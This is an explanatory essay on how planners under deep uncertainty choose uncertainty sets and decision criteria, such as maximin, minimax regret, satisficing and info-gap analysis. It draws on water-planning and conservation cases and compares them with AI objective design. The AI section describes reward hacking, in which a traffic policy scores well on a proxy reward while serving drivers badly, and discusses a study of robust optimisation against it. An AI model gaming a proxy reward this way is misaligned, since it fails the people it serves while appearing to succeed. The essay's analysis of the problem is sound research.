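# How Planners Choose Uncertainty Sets, and What AI Objective Design Can Borrow

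## Deep uncertainty and guarantees that hold over a set

Planning under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices that depend on future conditions with no agreed probabilities. Engineers and public agencies use it for dams, water supply, flood defences and climate policy, where decisions have effects for decades. They test each plan against a large set of possible futures and prefer plans that perform acceptably across the set, rather than relying on one forecast or weighting many by likelihood. Their conclusions about a plan hold for the futures in the set but may not hold for others.

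Some recent methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same structure. Designers usually cannot write down exactly what people want from a system, so they assume that the true objective is somewhere in a set of candidates and prove that the system will perform acceptably if the assumption is right. Planners have been choosing and defending such sets for more than twenty years, so their work is a good place to look for methods.

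### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind the term in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to be grouped this way, such as a manufacturer's judgement of what customers will want.

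*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, gave the definition of deep uncertainty that US water planners still cite. A decision is deeply uncertain when analysts do not know, or the parties to the decision cannot agree on, at least one of these: the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities of the main unknowns, or the value of the possible outcomes. A decision can therefore be deeply uncertain even when each official is confident about the probabilities, if the officials' probabilities differ.

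Both conditions occur on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. *Managing the Colorado River for an Uncertain Future* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) cites a January 2020 forecast that put the coming year's inflow to Lake Powell, one of the river's two great reservoirs, between 6.4 and 12.8 million acre-feet, with a one-in-ten chance of less and a one-in-ten chance of more (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). This is risk in Knight's sense. Scientists can also describe many possible sequences of wet and dry years over several decades, but they cannot attach a probability to each. Wang and colleagues add a deeper level for events that nobody can describe in advance, and note that planners have no tools for it. Once someone can describe such an event, it becomes another scenario to test.

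Where the parties agree on probabilities, the standard method is to maximise expected utility. Plan $x$ scores $\sum_s p(s)\,u(x,s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of a state of the world $s$ and $u(x,s)$ is the value of the outcome of plan $x$ in that state. The method selects the plan with the highest score. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. Anyone can assign a subjective probability to anything, including the climate of 2080, but they argue that expert estimates of the far future are poor because experts consistently underestimate the chance that they will be surprised. They also argue that in a dispute each party will choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. The second objection is probably more durable, since better forecasting methods would not remove the incentive to choose favourable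 probabilities.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Colorado's largest dams, faced this problem when it prepared new operating rules for the years after 2026. Its overview of decision making under deep uncertainty, *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), describes the older practice, in which analysts simulate many sequences of river flow and report the percentage in which a reservoir falls below a critical level. That percentage depends heavily on which sequences the analysts include. One set is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past thirty years, another on the assumption that flow will keep declining, with larger swings. The Bureau expects a drier river but finds no scientific consensus on how likely each degree of drying is, so it has no good reason to trust one percentage over another.

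People have to decide which possibilities to consider before they can calculate anything. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that decision theorists start from a finished table, with a row for each available act, a column for each state of the world and a consequence in each cell. Even the rules for choosing without probabilities need that table. Planners who face deep uncertainty put much of their effort into building it, especially its columns.

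### The form of a conditional guarantee

The columns make up the uncertainty set, the collection of possibilities over which someone tests or guarantees a plan. Write $S$ for the set, $s$ for one possibility in it, $x$ for the plan, and $f(x,s)$ for how well the plan performs if $s$ turns out to be true. A conditional guarantee then has the form

$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad f(x,s) \ge c,$$

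where $c$ is the lowest acceptable level of performance. If the true state of the world, $s^*$, is in $S$, it follows that $f(x,s^*) \ge c$. No probabilities over $S$ appear in the claim, so people who disagree about them can still accept the same guarantee. The price is that the guarantee carries no information about how likely $s^*$ is to be in $S$.

In the Colorado analysis, each $s$ is a future, which consists of one sequence of river flows and a starting level for the reservoirs. The Bureau combined 400 flow sequences with 3 starting conditions to form an ensemble, or finite sample, of 1,200 futures, and simulated every plan in each one from January 2027 to December 2060. In one of the tests, a plan succeeds in a future only if Lake Powell stays above an elevation of 3,500 feet in every month. That elevation is ten feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate power. The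 Bureau reports the percentage of futures in which each plan succeeds. Only a score of 100 percent would be a guarantee over the ensemble, and it would cover only the 1,200 sampled futures. The Bureau designed the ensemble to keep the gaps between those futures small.

A plan that fails in part of a set can still carry a guarantee over the rest. Helgeson retells a simplified example from Brown and colleagues (2012) about the reservoirs that supply Boston. Brown and colleagues set a threshold of at least a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, then worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing reservoirs would reach it. Higher temperatures increase the water lost through evaporation and plants, so more rain has to make up the loss. The acceptable climates therefore lie on the wetter side of a sloping line on a chart of temperature against rainfall. The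 guarantee holds over those climates, at least in the model, because Brown and colleagues drew the line where it stops holding. The example includes both risk and deep uncertainty, since variation from year to year enters $f$ as a probability, while the long-run climate stays in $S$ without one.

A guarantee that holds over a set $S$ also holds over every subset of $S$, but it may fail if possibilities are added. Anyone can therefore get an impressive guarantee by making $S$ small enough. Readers learn little from the claim that a plan is robust unless they know which set it covers.

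### How a guarantee over a set can mislead

Even if the analysts' arithmetic is correct and their simulations give $f(x,s) \ge c$ for every $s$ in $S$, people who rely on the plan can still get a bad result.

The truth may lie outside $S$. Wang and colleagues report that the Colorado River's managers historically ran Lake Powell and Lake Mead on the assumption that future flows would resemble those on record. Most climate scientists expect lower and more variable flows. The Bureau of Reclamation concedes in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) that its 2007 guidelines are "not robust enough". It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from too narrow a view of the future, because the basin was also using more water than it received. The Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future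 Colorado River Operations* puts average inflows at 12.9 million acre-feet a year for 2000 to 2024, and average use, including evaporation, at 13.1 million for 2020 to 2024.

Simulation results can't reveal whether the future that will actually happen is among those simulated. Lempert and colleagues therefore advise analysts to err on the side of including futures that look implausible. If one of these futures turns out to affect the choice, analysts can examine it closely and remove it if it is absurd, but they never get to examine a future they rejected at the start.

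But the set can be too wide. A set that includes everything a computer can represent includes droughts long enough to empty any reservoir under any rules, so no useful plan passes. The analysts can then report that nothing is acceptable, or lower $c$ until the guarantee holds but is too weak to be useful. Lempert and colleagues make the same point about unconstrained sets, and ask that every future in the set be consistent with what people already know, such as the conservation of matter.

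Even a set of plausible futures can include some in which every plan fails. Lempert and colleagues found one in their trial study of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Their preferred strategy set limits on pollution and relaxed them if they proved too costly. In its worst future, it scored minus 10 percent on a measure of human welfare, and even the best available strategy scored minus 2 percent. A requirement to score zero or better in every future would therefore have ruled out all the strategies. Similarly, the Bureau of Reclamation reports that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts in deliveries may fail to stabilise the Colorado's reservoirs. Planners in this position can keep their original standard and look for new plans, or they can weaken it by accepting a lower threshold or arguing that the future in question does not belong in the set.

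The model that computes performance may also be wrong. Analysts can't observe $f(x,s)$ for a future that has not happened, so they estimate it with a simulation. If they knew that the estimate was never too high by more than some amount $e$, they could still guarantee performance of $c - e$. Under deep uncertainty they have no such bound. Lempert and colleagues argue that no test can settle what structure a long-term model should have, because it can't be validated against real data as an engineer's model can. Their example is World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which projected economic collapse as resources ran short. Economists objected that World3 left out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or switch to something else. Varying the model's inputs would not have revealed that omission.

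Analysts can move part of this problem into the set by letting each $s$ specify the model's equations as well as its inputs, though this helps only with errors that someone has thought of. Lempert and colleagues tried this by asking a panel of RAND experts for surprises that might defeat their preferred strategy. The panel proposed a technological leap, a global epidemic and a change in what future generations care about, and the researchers altered the model to represent each one. The strategy lost little in any of the three cases, but the researchers admitted that with more time, or more freedom to change the model, the panel could have found surprises that cast real doubt on it.

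### Objectives in the place of futures

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the counterpart of a plan is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Designers use the reward function to state their objective, but they seldom manage to state it exactly, so they train on a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the proxy but serves the true objective badly. For example, if designers reward a traffic controller for the average speed of cars on a motorway, a policy that keeps new cars waiting on the slip road could score very well and serve drivers badly.

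*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy to do well under the least favourable member of a candidate-objective set, which is the collection of reward functions or goals that a method or safety claim treats as possibly the true one. The paper defines its set using a reference policy, a known and accepted way of behaving. The set contains the reward functions that have a stated correlation, $r$, with the proxy across the situations the reference policy encounters. The paper also fixes the average and spread of the rewards in those situations, which only sets the scale.

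Their first theorem assumes that the true reward function lies in this "correlation-constrained uncertainty set" and gives a lower bound on how much more true reward the policy earns than the reference policy. The bound rises with the policy's proxy reward and falls as its behaviour moves away from that of the reference policy. The bound can be negative, but when it is positive it rules out reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues define as earning less true reward than the reference policy.

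One sentence from each field, in plain words:

- If the climate lies on the wetter side of the line, Boston's existing reservoirs have at least a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in any given year.
- If the true reward function lies in the candidate-objective set, the policy earns at least $c$ more true reward than the reference policy.

| Part of the claim | Boston's reservoirs | The reward theorem |
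|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the existing reservoirs, unchanged | a policy |
| $s$ | a climate | a reward function |
| $S$ | the climates on the wetter side of the line | the candidate-objective set |
| $f(x,s)$ | the chance of fully meeting demand in a year | true reward gained over the reference policy |
| $c$ | 95 percent | a bound that depends on the policy |

The AI claim can mislead in the same ways. If people's real objective correlates less with the proxy than the designers assumed, it lies outside the set and the theorem does not apply. The set can also be too wide. The correlation does not limit rewards in situations that the reference policy never enters, so some candidate objectives make those rewards arbitrarily low. No policy that enters those situations could have a guarantee, so Liu and colleagues restrict the theorem to policies that avoid them. The bound can also be miscalculated,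 because it depends on how often each policy enters each situation. Designers have to estimate those frequencies, and Liu and colleagues find that accurate estimates are crucial for robustness.

Planners are uncertain about the state of the world, such as the flow of a river or the climate of a city, while designers of AI objectives are mostly uncertain about what people want. The two kinds of uncertainty overlap somewhat, because the definition of deep uncertainty already includes disagreement about the value of outcomes. For that reason, Lempert and colleagues scored each of their strategies on four measures of human welfare.

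## How decision criteria turn a set into a choice

Few plans pass in every future of a large set, so planners usually have to rank plans that do well in some futures and badly in others, without agreed probabilities for averaging the results. Decision theorists have proposed many criteria for this, and *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven of them. The three that matter most here are maximin, minimax regret and the satisficing share.

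### Three criteria

Let $X$ be the plans under comparison and, as before, let $f(x,s)$ be the performance of plan $x$ in future $s$.

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, scores each plan by its worst result and selects the plan with the highest score:

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{s \in S}\ f(x,s).$$

A plan's worst result over $S$ is the highest threshold $c$ that it can guarantee if the future lies in $S$. Maximin therefore selects the plan with the highest such guarantee, regardless of how the plans compare in milder futures.

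Minimax regret comes from another statistician, Leonard Savage. The regret of a plan in a given future is its shortfall from the best available plan for that future:

$$r(x,s) = \max_{x' \in X} f(x',s) - f(x,s).$$

The criterion selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{s \in S}\ r(x,s).$$

A future in which every plan fails equally badly leaves all the plans tied under maximin, but it does not affect the choice under minimax regret, because every plan has zero regret in that future.

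The satisficing share is the fraction of futures in which a plan meets a threshold $c$:

$$\frac{\text{number of } s \in S \text{ with } f(x,s) \ge c}{\text{number of } s \in S}.$$

The Bureau of Reclamation's success percentages for Lake Powell are shares of this kind. If the set is a continuous range instead of a list, the share is calculated from lengths instead of counts.

### Two plans and a moving edge

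Suppose a water utility expects the inflow to its reservoir to fall by $d$ percent. Nobody can agree on probabilities for $d$, but the planners settle on a range from 0 to $D$. They measure reliability as the percentage of years in which the utility fully meets demand. Plan A depends heavily on the river and has a reliability of $95 - d$. Plan B puts part of the budget into a source that drought affects less, and has a reliability of $88 - 0.3d$. Both plans have a reliability of 85 at $d = 10$. Plan A is better if inflow falls by less than that, and plan B is better if it falls by more.

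Both plans do worst at the dry edge of the set, so maximin compares $95 - D$ for A with $88 - 0.3D$ for B. It selects A when $D$ is below 10 and B when $D$ is above 10.

Plan B's largest regret is 7 points, at $d = 0$, however far the set extends. Plan A has no regret until $d$ passes 10, and then its regret grows to $0.7D - 7$ at the edge of the set. The two plans' largest regrets are equal when $0.7D - 7 = 7$, so the minimax-regret choice changes from A to B at $D = 20$.

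For the satisficing share, suppose the threshold is a reliability of 80. Plan A meets it up to $d = 15$ and plan B up to about $d = 26.7$. Both plans have a share of 100 percent until $D$ reaches 15, and beyond that B has the higher share.

| Edge of the set, $D$ | Worst reliability, A and B | Largest regret, A and B | Share at 80 or more, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **87** and 85.6 | **0** and 7 | 100% and 100% |
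| 12 | 83 and **84.4** | **1.4** and 7 | 100% and 100% |
| 18 | 77 and **82.6** | **5.6** and 7 | 83.3% and **100%** |
| 40 | 55 and **76** | 21 and **7** | 37.5% and **66.7%** |

Bold marks the plan that each criterion selects. Every row uses the same plans and river model. Only the edge of the set changes, and this reverses the choice under both maximin and minimax regret. At $D = 18$, the two criteria also select different plans from the same set of futures. An official who wants plan B can get it by arguing for a drier edge or a different criterion, without disputing any of the simulations.

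The official can also change the choice by moving the threshold. If it rises from 80 to 90, plan B never passes, while plan A passes up to $d = 5$, so A has the larger share at every value of $D$. At $D = 40$, the official would then choose A, which could fall to 55, over B, which cannot fall below 76, because only A has any chance of passing. McPhail and colleagues (2018) associate a very high threshold with very high risk aversion, but here it has the opposite effect.

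Regret also depends on which plans are being compared. In the row for $D = 18$, minimax regret selects A. Suppose we add plan C, a desalination plant with a reliability of 86 regardless of the river's flow. The best available result in the driest future is now 86, so plan A's largest regret rises from 5.6 to 9. Plan C's is also 9, at $d = 0$, and plan B's is still 7. The criterion now selects B, even though A and B are unchanged and C will not be built.

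### When criteria agree

McPhail and colleagues explain such disagreements by splitting every criterion into three steps. Analysts first choose whether to record raw performance, regret, or a pass or fail for each future. They then decide which futures count, perhaps only the worst or all of them. Finally, they combine the remaining values into one score, for instance by averaging. Maximin uses raw performance in the worst future, minimax regret uses the largest regret in any future, and the share criterion averages passes and fails over all futures.

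Criteria tend to rank plans alike if they have similar steps, or if the plans keep much the same order from one future to the next. When one plan beats another in every future, none of the three criteria defined above can rank the better plan lower. The order of plans A and B reverses at $d = 10$, so the criteria can disagree about them.

McPhail and colleagues tested this account on three systems. In southern Adelaide, Australia, the options were combinations of desalination plants, stormwater schemes and rainwater tanks. At Lake Como in Italy, they were rules for releasing water, judged separately on flooding and on irrigation. For the Waas, an invented river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta, they were sequences of flood-protection measures. For each pair of criteria, the researchers calculated the percentage of pairs of options that both criteria ranked in the same order.

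| Case and measure | Options | Futures | Maximin and minimax regret | Maximin and average performance | Minimax regret and average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 72 | 125 | 46% | 41% | 95% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 19 | 28 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 19 | 28 | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Waas, flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Waas, casualties | 11 | 3,000 | 89% | 100% | 89% |

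Adelaide stands out because many of its options had a reliability of zero in their worst future. Maximin ranked all of those options equal, although they still differed on the other criteria. The 46 percent therefore mostly reflects ties under maximin, and only partly contradictory rankings. A very wide uncertainty set produces such ties under a worst-case criterion. Elsewhere, the three criteria in the table agreed on roughly nine in ten pairs or more. Criteria that score the shape of the spread of results, such as how sharply it peaks, agreed much less with the rest. The comparison gives no figures for the satisficing share.

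Two criteria can rank most pairs of plans the same way and still select different plans, because the few pairs they rank differently may be the ones at the top. Planners still have to decide which criterion suits their problem. *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) suggests starting from what the decision-makers fear. A public water authority that expects criticism if it builds a desalination plant that turns out to be unneeded has a reason to minimise regret. If failure would be disastrous, the paper advises giving more weight to the worst futures.

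### Changing the futures inside the set

In the two-plan example, the range of futures grew while their spacing stayed even. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the edges of the set and changed where the sampled futures lay between them.

Their test case was the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year for a century. Releasing more benefits the economy, but past a critical level the lake changes abruptly. Five inputs are uncertain, including the rate at which the lake removes pollution naturally, and each has a fixed range. The researchers placed futures within those ranges in three ways. The first spread them evenly, the second clustered them around four distinct points, as climate studies do when they run several models for each of a few emissions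 pathways, and the third lined them up from the best combination of inputs to the worst. The researchers built 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures, 18,000 in all, and used them to score 4,611 pollution policies on three performance measures with eleven criteria.

A policy's score often changed by more than 10 percent when one kind of set replaced another, but the policy rankings mostly stayed similar. The researchers compared rankings using a version of Kendall's tau, a statistic that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was clearly positive for most criteria, and the number of futures in a set had little effect on it.

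In the two-plan example, changing how futures are sampled can change the plans' scores without changing their ranking. Let $D$ be 40, and suppose analysts sample mild futures more densely, so that the density falls linearly from its peak at $d = 0$ to zero at $d = 40$. The share of futures in which plan A passes rises from 37.5 to about 61 percent, and plan B's share rises from 66.7 to about 89 percent. Plan B would stay ahead under any sampling, because it passes in every future in which A passes. The ranking by average performance, however, can depend on the sampling. Plan B has the better average once $D$ exceeds 20 under even sampling, but only once $D$ exceeds 30 under the denser sampling of mild futures.

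McPhail and colleagues (2020) found several exceptions. Rankings shifted more under criteria that measure the shape of the spread. They also shifted when analysts scored policies by their best result, because nearly every policy reached 100 percent reliability in some favourable future and small changes broke the ties. Scores were most sensitive for the two measures tied to the lake's abrupt change and less sensitive for economic benefit, which varies smoothly. The researchers warn that the specific results probably apply only to this case study.

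A later test on the same lake had similar results. McPhail and colleagues (2021) drew five sets of 20 futures, all by the same method, and the scores for one objective still differed by around 30 percent between most pairs of sets. Sets of 100 reduced the differences. Tau for the smaller sets ranged from about 0.7 to 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.7 means that 15 in every 100 pairs of plans change order. That is a small change across a long list, but it could easily include the two leading plans.

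The most important condition on the 2020 result is that every set came from the same fixed ranges. The result gives planners some reassurance about how they sample within agreed ranges, but not about where they set the limits of those ranges. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel and colleagues (2012) in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wide range. This is the same kind of reversal as the one between plans A and B.

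Other studies have varied the uncertainty range in real river basins. *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes* (Reis and Shortridge, 2020) evaluated reservoir options in Ethiopia using four distributions for the uncertain inputs. Wider distributions produced lower robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could also change which conditions analysts identified as dangerous. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (Quinn and colleagues, 2020) compared four sets for part of the Colorado basin. One was centred on recent history, one was drawn from climate projections, one came from reconstructions of the distant past, and the last was wide enough to span the others. The robustness rankings differed from set to set. Because the study ranked water users rather than plans, it does not directly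 contradict the lake results, but it shows that the choice of a supposedly neutral sample can change which users appear most at risk.

### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

If the way analysts sample futures affects the score, then the sampling is doing some of the work that probabilities do in an expected-utility calculation. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, turn this into an objection of principle. Applied to a set of futures, their argument runs roughly as follows:

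1. Under deep uncertainty, nobody has good grounds for assigning one particular set of probabilities to the futures. Planners give this as their reason for abandoning expected utility.
2. The satisficing share favours the plan that passes in the larger part of the set, so it needs a measure of how large each part is. Counting provides one by giving each of $n$ futures a size of $1/n$.
3. Exactly one of the futures is the true one.
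4. A measure that divides a total of 1 among possibilities, exactly one of which is true, behaves like a probability distribution.
5. Ranking plans by their share is therefore equivalent to ranking them by their probability of success, with all futures equally likely. That is a particular set of probabilities, which the first premise says nobody has grounds for.

Let $u(x,s)$ be 1 if plan $x$ passes in future $s$ and 0 if it fails. The share of the $n$ futures in which $x$ passes is then $\sum_s \tfrac{1}{n}\,u(x,s)$, which is the expected-utility formula with $p(s) = 1/n$. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence for their own robustness criterion in 1972.

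Planners who use the formula without holding the belief need some other reason to prefer a plan that passes in 800 futures to one that passes in 700. The obvious reason is that the actual future is more likely to be among the 800, which is itself a judgement of probability.

The method is easier to defend when the set contains probability distributions rather than futures. Planners can then ask whether a plan's expected performance is acceptable under most of the distributions that the evidence allows. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, no single distribution is correct, and the right response is to keep the whole set. If they are right, Premise 3 fails, because no member of the set is "the true one" and a measure of the set's size is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work, though they note that planners often call probabilities "unknown", which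 suggests that a correct distribution exists. They find the objection harder to escape for sets of futures, since one future will certainly happen.

Practitioners have several replies, and the simplest is to call the equal weights provisional. The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) explains that analysts treat futures as equally likely at first and judge their relevance or likelihood later, with the people affected. This lets people wait to discuss likelihood until they know which likelihoods matter. In the two-plan example with a threshold of 80, they need to consider only reductions in inflow between 15 and 26.7 percent, because the plans both pass or both fail everywhere else. The approach fails if analysts publish the share without making the later judgement, because the equal weights are then no longer provisional.

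Another reply is to use a rule that doesn't rely on counting futures, such as maximin or minimax regret. These rules need no measure of size, so the argument does not apply to them, but they let one or two extreme futures determine the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar complaint about rules that consider only the most pessimistic and most optimistic probability distributions. Such rules may reject a plan that does far better under moderate conditions because it does very slightly worse at an extreme.

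Analysts can also keep the weights and vary them. Robalino and Lempert (2000), as described by Mogensen and Thorstad, compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and subsidies for new technology. They mapped which policy did better for each pairing of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that breaks standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination did better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. People who disagree about the exact probabilities can still agree that both are at least moderate. Doss-Gollin and Keller (2023), in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, warn that treating all projections as equally likely can understate risks and hide deep uncertainty. They propose weighting futures explicitly, using several subjective distributions.

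Practitioners lose little by conceding this, since McPhail and colleagues (2021) already say that robustness measures generally involve "implicit probabilistic assumptions". Equal weighting does the most harm when nobody states it, or when two plans pass in different futures and planners choose between them only by counting the futures in which each passes. The weights do not matter when one plan passes in every future where its rival does.

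### Why good enough instead of best

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should satisfice. Planners can seek a robust plan without setting a threshold. They could instead choose the plan that is the best available in the most futures. The decision theorist Martin Starr, whose "domain criterion" is an ancestor of the satisficing share, originally proposed something like this. He considered every possible assignment of probabilities to the states of the world and favoured the option with the highest expected value under the most assignments.

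The usual defence of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time search through options and stop at the first acceptable one. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this justifies satisficing only as a way of searching. Planners who have already simulated all their plans and can compare them save no effort by ignoring which is best.

They offer a different defence, drawn from voting theory, that treats each member of the set as a voter. Counting the cases in which a plan is best resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, while counting the cases in which it is good enough resembles approval voting, where each voter names every acceptable candidate. Plurality voting can split votes between similar candidates. In the earlier example with $D = 18$, plan A is best in 10/18 of the range, about 56 percent, and plan B in about 44 percent. If the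 utility's engineers replace A with two slightly different versions, each best in half of A's futures, the versions get about 28 percent each and B wins. With approval voting, both versions keep nearly all of A's support. A criterion should not depend on how finely engineers divide a plan into variants, because that choice is largely arbitrary.

This defence works only for a fixed threshold. Lempert and colleagues usually define satisfactory performance as low regret, partly because officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. But adding an option can change the regret of the others, as plan C showed, so a regret threshold is open to the same kind of spoiler. Mogensen and Thorstad think this problem outweighs the fear of looking foolish. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic and still have zero regret if no available policy could have prevented it. They leave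 the question open, because a voting method without a threshold might turn out to be better than either kind of threshold.

Some practitioners would question whether their methods are rules of choice. Lempert and colleagues have described robust decision making as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Mogensen and Thorstad accept this description but answer that the same researchers recommend robustness and satisficing as especially suitable under deep uncertainty, and that any decision aid must assume something about what makes a decision good. If the methods are only rules of thumb, they should have a record of success, but nobody can yet observe how decisions with effects over many decades turned out. Thorstad later made a more favourable case in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, proposing that several of these methods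 are heuristics that institutions can use across a broad range of problems.

The most practical reason to satisfice is that some thresholds exist before the analysis begins. A dam stops generating power below a certain water level, and a city either has enough water or does not. McPhail and colleagues (2021) recommend a simple pass or fail in such cases. Where water restrictions tighten as supply falls, they recommend also recording the size of the shortfall. With a threshold of 80 and $D = 40$, plan A's worst shortfall is 25 points and plan B's is 4, but the satisficing share does not include this difference.

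## Info-gap analysis and sets that grow from a best estimate

Maximin, minimax regret and the satisficing share all need a set with fixed edges, and moving the dry edge changed the choice between plans A and B. In info-gap decision theory, planners instead start with the performance threshold they need to meet, then calculate how far the truth can lie from their best estimate before a plan might fall short.

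Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases in which people have an estimate but know neither the probabilities nor the largest possible error. Many conservation biologists use it. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher in Melbourne, has campaigned against it since 2006.

### From a best estimate to a robustness curve

An info-gap analysis needs a model that gives the performance $f(x,s)$ of each plan, a requirement $c$, and a best estimate $\tilde{s}$ surrounded by a family of nested sets, $U(\alpha,\tilde{s})$. The set contains only the estimate when $\alpha$, the horizon of uncertainty, is 0, and it expands as $\alpha$ grows. Ben-Haim (2010) explains that analysts do not estimate $\alpha$, and that the sets usually expand without limit. They stop only where physics or a definition imposes a bound. For example, a mass cannot be negative,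 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

The robustness of a plan is the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement throughout the set:

$$\hat{\alpha}(x,c) = \max\left\{\alpha \ge 0 :\ \min_{s \in U(\alpha,\tilde{s})} f(x,s) \ge c\right\}.$$

Info-gap analysis gives a conditional guarantee by reversing the maximin procedure. The planner fixes a threshold and finds the largest set, of a given shape, over which a plan is guaranteed to meet it, whereas in maximin the planner fixes the set and finds the highest threshold that a plan can guarantee over it.

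Suppose the water utility's best estimate is that inflow will fall by 5 percent. Let $U(\alpha)$ contain every reduction within $\alpha$ percentage points of 5, but none below zero. Both plans become less reliable as inflow falls, so the worst case is the largest reduction, $5+\alpha$. Plan A's worst reliability is therefore $90-\alpha$ and plan B's is $86.5-0.3\alpha$. Setting each equal to $c$ gives a robustness of $90-c$ for A and $(86.5-c)/0.3$ for B.

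| Required reliability | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | **21.7** |
| 85 | 5 | 5 |
| 86 | **4** | 1.7 |
| 90 | **0** | fails at the estimate |

The ranking reverses at a requirement of 85. Planners who disagree about the requirement can still agree on plan B if they all need less than 85. Robustness falls as the requirement rises, and it reaches zero when the requirement equals the model's prediction. Plan A's predicted reliability is 90, so a utility that needs 90 from it has no room for error in the unfavourable direction. Ben-Haim concludes that planners should not choose a plan for its predicted performance alone.

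Info-gap lets the utility rank the plans without deciding where the set ends, but the utility still has to judge whether a robustness of 21.7 is enough. Ben-Haim calls "how robust is robust enough?" a value judgement. To make that judgement, the utility needs some view of how far inflow could fall, so it has to consider where the set should end after ranking the plans.

A second measure, opportuneness, concerns pleasant surprises. It is the smallest horizon at which a plan could reach some better-than-expected level $w$:

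$$\hat{\beta}(x,w) = \min\left\{\beta \ge 0 :\ \max_{s \in U(\beta,\tilde{s})} f(x,s) \ge w\right\}.$$

A smaller value is better. For a reliability of 92, plan A scores 2, because it reaches that level if inflow falls by 3 percent instead of 5. Plan B never reaches 92, since its reliability peaks at 88. Ben-Haim expects most designers to rely mainly on robustness, because they are rightly averse to risk.

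### Estimates and shapes in a conservation problem

*Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) applied info-gap analysis to the Sumatran rhinoceros, which by the mid-1980s survived only in a few small populations. Maguire and colleagues (1987) had recommended captive breeding because it had the highest expected utility. The breeding programme failed to increase numbers, and the captures harmed some wild populations.

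Regan and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that exactly one of four threats is driving the decline. Each option's score is the chance that the population persists for 30 years under that threat.

| | Poaching | Loss of habitat | Demographic accidents | Disease | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the threat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Score of translocation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
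| Score of a new reserve | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Score of captive breeding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | **0.195** |

The researchers based the probabilities on their reading of the literature and assigned the chances of persistence subjectively, for illustration. For simplicity, they used sets in which every number may deviate from its estimate by up to the same fraction $\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At a horizon of 0.5, the 0.9 for captive breeding under poaching could be as low as 0.45, while the 0.01 under demographic accidents could fall only to 0.005.

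On the paper's graph, captive breeding is the best option until the horizon reaches about 0.15, where the new reserve becomes better. Beyond about 0.4, captive breeding is the worst of the three. It is the most robust option if managers require an expected chance of persistence of at least 0.12. If they lower the requirement to 0.07, the new reserve becomes the most robust, with a robustness of about 0.34. No option can meet a requirement above 0.2.

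Applying the paper's formula to its own table gives the same reversal much later, near 0.41. In that calculation, the new reserve and captive breeding are almost tied at a requirement of 0.07. Either way, the reversal happens because the worst case shifts probability towards demographic accidents, such as a run of chance deaths in a tiny population, where captive breeding does worst. The worst case also shrinks every chance of persistence by the same fraction, but this doesn't change the order of the options.

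The programme's failure is weak evidence for the method, because wrong probabilities and utilities are only one of several possible explanations that Regan and colleagues list. Another is that the original analysis omitted some relevant states of the world, and widening the intervals around the four listed threats would not have corrected that omission.

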